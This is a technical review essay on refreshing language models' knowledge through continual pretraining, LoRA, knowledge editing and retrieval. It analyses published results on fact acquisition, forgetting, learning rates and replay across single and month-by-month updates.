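# Knowledge refresh versus skill acquisition in the continual pretraining of language models

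## What it means to refresh a model's knowledge

A knowledge refresh is a change to a language model intended only to add or correct facts about the world. Models eventually need one because they learn from a fixed collection of text, which goes out of date. But the training that gives a model its facts also gives it abilities and habits, and the model stores all of them in the same parameters. Whether a developer can update the facts without changing the rest is a technical question, and it would also become a legal one if lawmakers prohibited changes to AI systems after release.

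### How a model gets its knowledge, and when it stops

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Large models have billions of weights, and developers set them by training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of ways to keep training language models, write the quantity that this process pushes down, the loss, as

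L = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens in the passage and P is the probability that the model gave to the token wₜ after seeing the ones before it. A token that the model rated at 90% adds about 0.1 to the sum; one that it rated at 1% adds about 4.6. An improbable token therefore pushes harder on the weights than a predictable one, and the name of a minister who took office last month is an improbable token. That is how new text teaches new facts. But nothing in the formula marks off the tokens that carry a fact from those that carry a step in a proof, a line of code or a tone of voice. They all go into one sum and pull on one set of weights.

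Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but not much good at answering a request. Post-training shapes how the model answers. Developers show it examples of good answers, or reward some outputs and penalise others, basing the reward on human preferences or on an automatic check of a sum or a program. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) also credit post-training with much of what models can do in reasoning and coding.

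The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing, though the drop is gradual rather than sharp. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Yet OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has the company's web crawl running to about May and puts the latest data collection at 6 August, four weeks before the model went on sale in the European Union. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one cutoff for reliable knowledge and another for training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's answers reflect, which can differ from one source in the training data to the next. These dates can be far apart. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that the company stated January 2025, the model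 itself gave April 2024, and a statistical search found two breaks in the model's knowledge, at February 2023 and December 2024.

A model's knowledge starts to go out of date after its training cutoff. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) uses the example of the world's richest person. Elon Musk held the title at the start of 2024, Bernard Arnault took it on 28 January, Jeff Bezos in March, Arnault again in April and Musk again in June. In September 2025 a jump in Oracle's share price put Larry Ellison ahead for a day. Training data that ends in 2023 includes none of these changes. Overwriting the old name with the new one would be a poor fix, because the right answer for March 2014 is still Bill Gates and the right answer for "during 2024" is three people. Correcting a fact mostly means adding a new one with its date and keeping the old one linked to the period when it was true.

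### Four ways to bring a model up to date

The simplest way to update a model's knowledge is to train a new model from random weights on a newer collection of text. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra this way, as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". No weights carry over, though something may carry over through the data, since OpenAI also trained it on text that its earlier models had written. A model made this way is a replacement rather than a refresh, because it has new skills as well as new facts and has gone through post-training again from the start.

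Continual pretraining starts from the finished weights and continues the same next-token training on new text. If W stands for the old weights, the new weights are W + ΔW, and in ordinary continual pretraining every entry of ΔW can differ from zero. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes W, trains two small matrices B and A, and adds their product to get W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 17 million numbers, but a LoRA of rank 16 trains only about 131,000. The developer can store those numbers in a separate file and remove them from the model later. While they are in the model, they act on every input, so LoRA limits the size of a change without determining its content.

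A developer also has to choose whether to continue training the base model or the finished, post-trained one. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, train base models on web pages from after their cutoff and then post-train two of them. Padmanabhan and colleagues consider it infeasible to repeat post-training for each update, so they train the finished model directly. Both choices make it hard to change only the model's factual knowledge. Training the finished model on raw text alters weights that post-training had set. Returning to the base model requires another round of post-training, whose purpose is to shape skill and behaviour. Both approaches also risk catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier knowledge or skill caused by training on new data. Developers usually guard against this with replay, which mixes some of the old training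 data into the new.

Knowledge editing changes one fact at a time. *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) defines it as finding, for a prompt c and a desired answer u, a new model M′ that returns u with high probability when given c and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old model M. In their example, c is "the prime minister of the UK is" and u is "Rishi Sunak", which is now out of date. Here ΔW is zero almost everywhere, because the editor changes only a few chosen matrices; some methods leave the original weights alone and put the new answer in an added store. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) explains that the facts usually come as triplets of subject, relation and object. Padmanabhan and colleagues object that news arrives as documents, which somebody must first turn into triplets.

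Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so ΔW = 0. For each question, the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the question. *MedKIT* (2026), a comparison of updating methods, attributes retrieval's stability over successive updates to the unchanged weights. But the old knowledge is still in those weights and can override the retrieved documents. For example, SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, removed its function `scipy.histogram` in favor of `numpy.histogram`. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models notices of changes like this one together with the new documentation, and the models still sometimes wrote the old calls.

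The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers keep deployed systems current by combining continual fine-tuning with access to databases of recent facts, and that this lets capabilities "accumulate across successive training rounds". So companies' ordinary updates do not aim to be purely factual. A knowledge refresh in the strict sense, which would update only facts, is narrower and would have to be done deliberately.

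### Facts, skills and dispositions

A fact is something about the world that a model can state, while a skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task on inputs the model has not seen before. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024)�traces models' answers back to the pretraining documents behind them. To test facts, the study asked for the tallest mountain in the world and its height (Mount Everest, 29,029 feet). To test a skill, it used arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, which the model works out in two steps. The model can only guess Everest's height if the training text doesn't include it, but it can solve that arithmetic problem without having seen it, so long as enough of the text shows how to do such arithmetic.

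A disposition is how a model tends to behave, as distinct from what it is able to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls this a "propensity" and gives ultracrepidarianism, the habit of speaking on matters outside one's knowledge, as one example. When asked who won an election held after their cutoff, one model might decline to answer and another might name a winner, even though both may have the same knowledge. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that such tendencies need to be measured separately, because a model can fail at a task it is able to do. For example, an update that made a model refuse more mathematics questions would lower its mathematics score without changing its mathematical ability.

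These working definitions overlap. Padmanabhan and colleagues count following instructions as a skill, but it could equally be called a disposition. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) divides knowledge into factual knowledge, which covers definitions, concepts and relationships, and procedural knowledge, which consists of steps that carry over from one problem to others of its type. Procedural knowledge is hard to separate from skill, since the method of long division is both text that a model can recite and a procedure to carry out.

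Updates to programming libraries are hard to classify because they involve both knowledge and skill. *CodeUpdateArena*, by Liu, Pandit and colleagues, tests models on invented changes to real functions. For example, the sorting function `numpy.argsort` gains an argument called `reverse`, which switches between ascending and descending order. A model that can state the fact that this argument exists may still lack the skill to write a program that uses it to solve a problem. To check that a program uses the change, the benchmark runs it with both versions of the function. The program must pass every test with the new version and fail at least one with the old. A program that sorts the old way and then reverses the list itself is rejected because it passes with both versions.

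Whether this update counts as factual depends on what the model could already do. A model that could sort a list and reverse it gains no new kind of task, but that reasoning would not cover a new function that does something no earlier function did. A published description of a software vulnerability raises the same problem with higher stakes. The description is factual information, but it may also give a model that can already write attack code what it lacked to exploit the vulnerability.

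### Three things "separately" can mean

The claim that a model's knowledge can be updated separately from its skills may be about the data, the weights or the effects.

The claim about data is that the new training text contains only facts. Anyone with access to the text can check this by reading at least a sample. Ordinary web text contains much more than facts. Öncel and colleagues use FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen because they would help a reader learn a topic, and that filter should favour explanations and worked examples. Padmanabhan and colleagues use 5,000 synthetic news-style passages, each about a change to some person or organisation, which come much closer to containing only facts. A developer who replays old mathematics and code alongside the new text to protect the model's skills also puts skills in the data.

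The claim about weights is that those changed in a refresh store only facts. Retrieval satisfies this trivially because it changes no weights. For the other methods, testing the claim requires knowing what the changed weights do, not just where they are (in a LoRA file, or in a few edited matrices). Chen and colleagues are sceptical of the claim in general, writing that new updates "do not merely append isolated facts" but disturb patterns that already encode earlier behaviour. They offer this view as a framework for their survey, and only experiments could show how large the disturbance is in a given update.

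The claim about effects is that only the model's factual answers change, whatever happens inside it. This can be checked by testing the model before and after the update. Padmanabhan and colleagues formalize the test with one set of questions about the new documents and another set of general tasks. They count an update as successful if the model scores high on the new documents and its score on the general tasks drops little. A developer would want this, but the criterion doesn't detect added skill, because a model that improved at the general tasks would also pass. Averages can also mislead, so Öncel and colleagues measure acquisition, the share of questions that go from wrong to right, and forgetting, the share that go from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is acquisition minus forgetting. If 10 questions in 100 go each way, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the answers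 have switched between right and wrong.

None of the three claims guarantees the others. Training only on news could still weaken a model's arithmetic or change how it behaves, while training on unsorted web pages could leave every measured skill unchanged. Retrieval may let a model do a job it could not do the day before, without any change to its weights, by supplying the manual for an unfamiliar tool.

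A ban on changing a model after release would cover knowledge refreshes unless it exempted them. Most providers already leave the weights of a released version alone, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, and release a new version instead, so the ban would first have to define when a new version counts as the old model with changes. An exemption would then need a criterion that someone other than the developer can check. A criterion based on the training data would require access to the text, and OpenAI's public summary, which covers more than 10 trillion tokens in a few sentences, is far too coarse. A criterion based on the weights would require inspectors to interpret the numbers, while the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. A criterion based on effects could be tested from outside, provided that people can agree which skills and dispositions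 to test and how much change is too much.

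## What one update on new web pages changes

Öncel and colleagues ran one round of continual pretraining on recent web pages, the most ordinary kind of update, and measured its effect on new facts, old facts and general ability. They updated six base models with public weights: OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Gemma-3-1B from Google. The number before each B is the approximate size in billions of weights. They conclude that most of the models learned newer facts with almost no loss of old facts or general ability. The averages support this, but the detailed results are less consistent. Part of what looks like new knowledge, lost knowledge or new skill is probably a change in how the models answer test questions.

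### The training pages and the tests

The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on the same collection, says that a language model graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller model learned from those 450,000 grades to score the rest. The usual threshold of 3 discards about 92% of pages. Öncel and colleagues set higher thresholds of 4 for their main slice, about 6 billion tokens, and 3.5 for a broader slice, about 40 billion. For the five models with a cutoff of December 2023, the pages came from crawls between March 2024 and June 2025. For Gemma-3-1B, which has a later cutoff, the crawls started in mid-August 2024.

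The test for facts was Daily Oracle, a set of questions about the news. Every day a program picks six articles, and a language model writes two true/false and two multiple-choice questions about each (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024, *Are LLMs Prescient?*). One question asks what the starting price of Google's Pixel 8a phone will be as of May 2024 and offers four price ranges. It uses the future tense because Dai and colleagues built the set to test forecasting, and a filter screens out questions that people could have answered before the article came out. A model trained on later text may recall the price, but a model without that text can still make an informed guess, which matters when interpreting the results.

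Öncel and colleagues split the questions at each model's cutoff. The December 2023 cutoff left about 25,000 older questions and 9,700 newer ones. Their main score, macro-F1, gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model that answers "yes" to every question scores badly.

To test general ability, they used thirteen standard benchmarks. Six test everyday physical and social reasoning (PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, COPA, SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA), and four test science at roughly school level (OpenBookQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge). The others are Basic Arithmetic, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects).

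### Newer and older facts

Scores on newer questions rose in five of the six models, and the average gain across all six was 0.043. Scores on older questions also rose, by 0.027 on average, whereas simple forgetting would have lowered them.

| Model | Pretraining tokens per weight | Change on newer questions | Change on older questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
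| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Both averages are statistically significant at the conventional threshold across the six models (p = 0.031 and 0.034). But when Öncel and colleagues retrained two of the models, scores moved by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes in the table could be noise. They suspect that models with more pretraining per weight have less capacity for new facts. The results fit that idea except for Llama-3.1-8B, but six models are too few to establish it.

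Only about 1% of the questions come from articles in the 6-billion-token slice, so Öncel and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a second set of questions, written from articles that were in the training text. The gains were about the same, which rules out simple memorising of pages. The similarity is also slightly odd, since a model that learns facts by reading should do better on pages it has read.

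A third set of questions came from pages published after the last training page, so the training text could not contain the answers. Five of the six models still improved on these questions. The average gain across all six was 0.028, about two-thirds of the gain on newer questions generally. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to better-aligned knowledge and reasoning, since a model that knows the state of the world in June 2025 can guess better about July. This explanation is plausible, and better guessing would be a real benefit of a refresh.

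But the models may also have become better at answering this type of question. On newer true/false questions, Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.60, while its macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common among the right answers to these questions, so a macro-F1 well below the accuracy means that the original model gave one answer much more often than the other. Most of the rise in macro-F1 came from the update removing this imbalance, which is closer to changing a habit than to learning new facts. OLMo2-7B gives stronger evidence of learning, because its accuracy on the same kind of question rose from 0.54 to 0.63.

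### The general tasks

Each model's average score over the thirteen tasks stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. The average change across the six models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01. Öncel and colleagues report that scores on eleven of the tasks stayed within 0.02 of their starting values in every model. The exceptions were ARC-Challenge, which rose in all six models, and CommonsenseQA, which fell by up to 0.06, mostly in the two OLMo2 models.

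Their full results don't quite match that description. ARC-Challenge rose from 0.41 to 0.45 in OLMo2-1B and by 0.02 or 0.03 in Llama-3.2-3B, but was unchanged to two decimals in OLMo2-7B and in the best-scoring version of Llama-3.2-1B. CommonsenseQA fell by 0.06 in OLMo2-7B and, based on the rounded scores, by 0.07 in OLMo2-1B. BoolQ should be one of the eleven tasks that barely changed, but it rose from 0.62 to 0.72 in OLMo2-1B and from 0.79 to 0.84 in OLMo2-7B. Basic Arithmetic fell from 0.92 to 0.88 in OLMo2-7B.

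The model that gained most on the news also got better at questions about a passage, but worse at commonsense questions and arithmetic. Its average score was 0.73 both before and after the update, so the average alone doesn't show these changes.

Öncel and colleagues interpret the fall in CommonsenseQA scores as a side effect of learning, since the models that learned the most news also had the largest falls. Gemma-3-1B doesn't fit this pattern: it gained nearly as much on the news as OLMo2-7B, but its CommonsenseQA score stayed at 0.24. However, that score had very little room to fall, because guessing among CommonsenseQA's five options gets 0.20.

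The pages themselves may explain the gains on ARC-Challenge. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that models pretrained on the educational pages do much better on ARC and MMLU than models pretrained on ordinary web text.

The benchmarks consist of short questions, mostly with a few fixed options. None tests whether the model can write a program, work through a long problem or act as an agent that takes a series of steps with tools. Öncel and colleagues also did not test dispositions such as refusing harmful requests. Their largest model has 8 billion weights, and they acknowledge that it is an open question whether the results hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

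### Answers gained and answers lost

Öncel and colleagues also compared the answers one by one. Pooling 191 pairs of acquisition and forgetting rates from all their training runs, they found that the two rates rise together (a correlation of 0.68), and they fitted a line:

forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

Suppose that an update turns 200 of 1,000 answers from wrong to right. Acquisition is then 0.20, and the line gives a forgetting rate of 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.025 = 0.145, so 145 answers go from right to wrong and the net gain is 55. On the same line, an update that gains fewer than about 63 answers loses more than it gains. Of the actual runs, 82% gained more answers than they lost, but none combined large acquisition with almost no forgetting. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to networks storing facts in overlapping patterns of weights, so that writing a new fact disturbs others.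 Ordinary continual pretraining does nothing to steer changes away from the patterns already in use.

Many of those 145 answers probably aren't lost facts, because a model that guesses will also change its answers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) gives the extreme case, in which two models that answer true/false questions at random show 25% "forgetting" between them even though no knowledge was lost. The first model is right half the time, and the second is then wrong on half of those questions.

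They also propose a correction. Assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, then the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). The share that goes from right to wrong by chance alone is that figure before the update, multiplied by the share of wrong answers after it:

chance forgetting = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

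OLMo2-7B, for example, answered 54% of the newer true/false questions correctly before the update and 63% after it. With two options, chance forgetting is 0.46 × 0.37, or about 17% of the questions. The model went from right to wrong on 13.1%. The next table compares the flips that Öncel and colleagues counted on newer true/false questions with the result of this formula for the accuracies they report.

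| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right to wrong expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 25.3% | 13.1% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| OLMo2-1B | 21.5% | 16.7% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1% | 13.2% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 14.2% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7% | 11.8% | 19% |

In five of the six models, guessing would produce more lost answers than the update did. The dates of the questions also suggest guessing rather than forgetting. All six models lost a larger share of true/false answers on events after their cutoff than on events before it. A model can hardly forget the outcome of an event it never read about, so most of its right answers about events after the cutoff must have been guesses or forecasts.

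The models may still have forgotten some facts. The formula assumes that guesses before and after the update are independent, but an updated model starts from the old weights and will often repeat its old guess. This is probably why most of the real counts fall below the predicted ones. The correction therefore removes too much and could miss some true forgetting. A lost fact can also go undetected because the model then guesses right. On the multiple-choice questions, five of the six models lost a larger share of older answers than of newer ones, which hints at real losses. Guessing inflates the gains as well. For OLMo2-7B, the same correction cuts acquisition on newer true/false questions from 25.3% to about 8%.

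The flip counts also conflict with the reported accuracies for OLMo2-7B on older true/false questions. Acquisition minus forgetting should equal the change in accuracy, but the flips give a gain of 16.7 points and the reported accuracies give a gain of 7. The fitted line is therefore best taken as a rough description.

A model that no longer gives an answer it once knew may still hold the knowledge. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, one after another, and tracked the log-probability it gave to a sentence stating each fact. When the training only repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model ended up failing every question about many of the earlier facts, but a median of 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained for those facts. Harmon and colleagues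 found another cause of lost answers in models with extra pretraining on code. When asked who was the president of the US, such a model might add code to its answer, which makes the answer hard for the grading program to find. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing how models acquire facts, shows that models both learn and forget facts throughout ordinary pretraining, so some turnover is normal.

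### How far each step moves the weights

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Öncel and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B at rates from 1e-6 (0.000001) to 3e-4 (0.0003). Its combined score on the news questions rose from 0.46 before training to a peak of 0.51 at a rate of 3e-5, then fell to 0.45 at 3e-4. Its average on the thirteen general tasks, also 0.46 before training, barely changed at rates up to 3e-5, then rose to 0.52 at 3e-4. The researchers think recalling a specific fact depends on a precise pattern of weights that large steps destroy, while general ability is spread more widely and is harder to damage.

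If this is right, facts and skills respond differently to the same training, and a developer could pick a learning rate that updates the facts and leaves the skills nearly unchanged. Gemma-3-1B comes close to that at 3e-5, where its news score rises by 0.05 and its general average by less than 0.01.

The evidence for the other half of the finding, that skills improve at high learning rates, is much weaker. Three tasks account for the entire rise in the general average at 3e-4: SciQ went from 0.43 to 0.86, BoolQ from 0.38 to 0.62 and ARC-Easy from 0.46 to 0.64. The average of the other ten fell slightly. The two BoolQ scores add up to 1, a pattern that a model would produce if it switched from always answering "no" to always answering "yes", without understanding the passages any better.

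The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists scores of 63.2% on BoolQ and 73.0% on ARC-Easy for the same base model. The training at 3e-4 may have mostly taught the model to handle Öncel and colleagues' test format, bringing out ability it already had.

Basic Arithmetic fits the definition of a skill better than most of these tasks, but its score fell. Gemma-3-1B scored 0.55 originally, 0.53 at 3e-5, the best learning rate for news, and 0.47 at the highest rate. The small drop at 3e-5 suggests that an update at a modest learning rate disturbs skills only a little, not that facts and skills are stored separately.

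Öncel and colleagues ran this detailed sweep on one model and say that other families may behave differently. They recommend a learning rate of about 3e-5 when the aim is factual recall, but in their own results OLMo2-1B did best at 1e-6. At 2.6e-5, its combined news score fell to 0.44, below the original model's 0.45.

### LoRA and later post-training

Training a LoRA worked about as well as training all the weights. On Gemma-3-1B, the best LoRA settings scored 0.52 on the news questions, against 0.51 for a full update on the same pages at a learning rate of 3e-5. On Llama-3.2-3B, the score on newer questions rose from 0.484 to 0.525 with a rank-128 LoRA, 0.534 with a rank-256 LoRA, and 0.540 with full training. Öncel and colleagues found that LoRA saved memory but not time, because each step still runs through the whole frozen model.

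A LoRA can affect a model's skills as well as its knowledge, even though a developer can remove it later. In one rank-128 run with a high learning rate, Gemma-3-1B's arithmetic score fell from 0.55 to 0.42, a larger drop than in any of the full updates.

All these results are for base models. Öncel and colleagues also post-trained original and updated versions of OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the same published recipe, Tulu 3. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates good answers, and continues with direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

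The gains remained after SFT. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 38% of newer multiple-choice questions correctly without the update and 47% with an update at a learning rate of 1e-5. For OLMo2-7B, accuracy on newer true/false questions was 52% without the update and 57% with it. DPO then slightly increased the updated OLMo2-7B's accuracy and slightly reduced the updated Llama-3.1-8B's. Two models are too few to explain this difference.

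Post-training may have made more difference than the update. Before any update, Llama-3.1-8B answered 49% of the newer multiple-choice questions correctly as a base model and 38% after SFT. The two scores are not directly comparable, because only the post-trained models had to write out their answers.

### Why old pages protect the model

The older facts most likely held up because most of the "new" pages were old. FineWeb-Edu draws on Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a new sample of the web every few weeks or months. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest were repeat visits, though the pages may have changed since. Training on these pages works as replay, without anyone having to choose old material and mix it in.

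The repeats are there because removing them makes the collection worse. Penedo and colleagues first deleted duplicates across all 96 crawls, keeping the most recent copy, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. For a 2013 crawl, they trained one model on the text that survived and another on a de-duplicated version of the deleted text, and the second model was better. The surviving text had more advertisements, keyword lists and bad formatting, presumably because good pages stay online and reappear in later crawls. The researchers settled on removing duplicates only within each crawl.

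Earlier experiments also suggest that replay matters. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) lists as an established finding that stored knowledge is fragile under continual pretraining without replay. But Öncel and colleagues did not train a comparison model on new addresses alone, so replay is a good explanation that their study has not tested. They argue that a truly separate set of pages is impossible to build, since most developers keep their training data secret. A partial test still seems possible, because Common Crawl's records show which addresses are new.

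A rule that allowed only new facts in the training data would exclude the old explanations and worked examples that probably preserve the model's existing knowledge and skills.

Training on more text helped little. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-1B had the same news scores with the 40-billion-token slice as with the 6-billion-token slice, and OLMo2-1B scored only slightly higher on newer questions with the larger slice (0.51 versus 0.49). For Gemma-3-1B, seven passes over the smaller slice were no better than one. In the two models that Öncel and colleagues tracked during training, scores levelled off within the first third of the run.

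### A narrower recipe that teaches more

After training on billions of tokens, the best updated model in the study still answered only 53% of newer multiple-choice questions correctly. Training on general text is an inefficient way to teach a model particular facts. In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) instead trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, intensively on just 128 Japanese news articles about culture and entertainment, all from after its cutoff.

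Each round of the method has three stages, all using LoRA. First, another language model paraphrases each article 200 times, changing the wording and order but keeping names, dates and numbers, and the model being updated trains on these 25,600 paraphrases as in continual pretraining. Second, it trains on 50 questions and answers about each article. Third, it answers the questions itself, and DPO trains it to prefer the correct answer to its own. This last stage is meant to stop it from giving outdated or invented answers.

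The model began at 2% on questions about the articles. After one round it answered 54% of newly written questions correctly, and over seven rounds it peaked at 68%. With 500 questions per article, it reached 82% in the second round. The test questions ask for names, dates and figures without offering options, so guesses are rarely right. The gain is therefore much stronger evidence of new knowledge than a few points on true/false questions, even though each score comes from a sample of only 100 questions, graded by a language model.

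Paraphrasing seems to help because a model that sees one fixed sentence learns the wording better than the fact. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as a metal that melts when it gets colder. They counted how often a model could state the relevant fact but not answer the actual question. This gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on repeated statements, and 3 to 4 points after training on 24 varied examples per fact.

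But paraphrases alone were not enough for Yamamoto and Kawahara. The model scored only 14% after the paraphrase stage of the first round, compared with 54% at the end of the round. When they left out one stage at a time, the final score was 9% without the paraphrases, 30% without the question-and-answer training and 25% without DPO. A large part of the success came from training the model in how to answer.

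The loss of general ability was also easier to see. On MT-Bench++, a Japanese benchmark of open-ended conversation, the model's overall score fell from 4.42 to 4.11 after the first round and to 3.81 after the seventh. Its reasoning score rose at first, from 4.17 to 4.43, but ended at 3.23, while its writing score ended higher than it began. Yamamoto and Kawahara call the loss minimal, which understates an overall fall of about 14%. They tested one model on one category of news, and they wanted a specialist, so they had less reason to preserve its other abilities. Their text was much closer to pure fact than the web pages Öncel and colleagues used, it included no general replay, and the model's general performance changed more.

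## Updating month after month

After one update on new web pages, the models that Öncel and colleagues tested had nearly the same average general scores as before. But keeping a model current requires repeated updates, and each one starts from the weights the last one produced, so small losses might accumulate, or later training might repair them. In an experiment with 113 monthly updates, models trained only on new pages became worse at predicting old ones, but their average score on general tasks ended equal to or slightly above its starting value.

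### Learning rates and replay in a chain

Pretraining normally ends with a very low learning rate, which lets the weights settle. A model would learn little from new data at that rate, so an update usually raises the rate and then lowers it again. A rolling refresh repeats this in every round, and each time the high rate can disturb older knowledge.

The developer also has to decide how much old text to mix in. Let α be the share of a round's tokens that comes from the newest month. A simple scheme spreads the other 1 − α evenly over all earlier months. If α is fixed at 1/2, the newest month always supplies half the tokens. If α = 1/t, where t is the number of months so far, every month gets an equal share, and by month 114 the newest one supplies less than 1% of the tokens.

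In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared such choices on 114 dumps (periodic releases) of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first dump, then updated it once for each of the other 113. The updates used either 110 or 330 billion further tokens in total, or about 1 or 3 billion per month. They filtered each dump without using later ones, because a filter built on recent text would have leaked future information into the early rounds.

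The basic schedule raised the learning rate to the same peak every month and then lowered it along a cosine curve. The best peak was 0.0001, one-thirtieth of the peak used in the initial pretraining. A variant also lowered the peak from month to month. Other runs changed the optimizer, added replay, or penalised changes to the model. One penalty applied to differences between the new and old models' outputs, and another to changes in the weights that mattered most for earlier months.

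For comparison, Li and colleagues retrained a model from scratch about every two years, seven times in all, each time on every dump available by then. The seven models used a total of 1.16 trillion tokens. The longer chain used 62% fewer, 440 billion including the initial pretraining, and produced a new model every month. Its 113 updates took about 4,500 H100 GPU-hours, or roughly three days on the researchers' 64 GPUs.

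### Results on the general web

The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Li and colleagues report the gap in log-perplexity between each model and the one they retrained in July 2024. A gap of 0.08 means perplexity is about 8% higher, and a negative gap means the updated model predicts the text better than the retrained one.

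Trained only on new pages, the longer chain did very well on each current month (a gap of −0.011) but badly on past months (0.082). Lowering the peak learning rate over time cut the gap on past months to 0.058. The penalty on changed outputs had no effect, and the penalty on important weights cut the gap to 0.055 but somewhat reduced new learning. Replay helped far more. When half of each round went to old months, the gap was 0.007 on both past and current pages. Combining half replay with the falling peak learning rate matched the retrained series on past pages and beat it on current ones.

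That is a good result for updating, but the comparison favours the chain, which had trained on 440 billion tokens by July 2024, while the last retrained model had trained on 220 billion. When Li and colleagues trained the chain on 220 billion as well, even the runs with replay stayed about 0.02 behind on past pages. Updating saves compute by not repeating the early training, but some of that saving has to go into extra training to make up the difference.

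Short trials can also mislead. The researchers chose their learning rates using only the first ten months, since a real developer would have no future data to tune on. Peak rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005 gave the same score on past pages over those months, but over the whole chain the higher peak left a gap of 0.072 and the lower one a gap of 0.062.

### Where replay helps and where it hurts

Li and colleagues also tested the models on text from narrower fields: Wikipedia passages that had or had not changed, accepted answers from StackExchange's question-and-answer sites, and the official documentation of the programming libraries NumPy and PyTorch. The next table gives the longer chain's gaps on material older than the model being tested. Smaller gaps are better.

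| Test text | New pages only | Half replay | Equal share for every month | Retrained series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.003 |
| Wikipedia, unchanged passages | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Wikipedia, changed passages | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| StackExchange, mathematics | 0.048 | 0.000 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| StackExchange, English usage | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
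| Stack Overflow (programming) | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0.106 | 0.035 |

Replay helps most with mathematics, which changes slowly and for which the dumps from before 2016 were the most useful. It hurts with Stack Overflow and PyTorch. This may be partly because replay reinforces outdated facts about fast-changing subjects, but that can't fully explain why it made the models worse even on older versions of the PyTorch documentation. Li and colleagues point out that PyTorch appeared only in 2016, so much of the replayed text predates it and takes up room that pages about PyTorch could have filled. NumPy is much older, and without replay the models got better at it until 2016 and then gradually forgot it.

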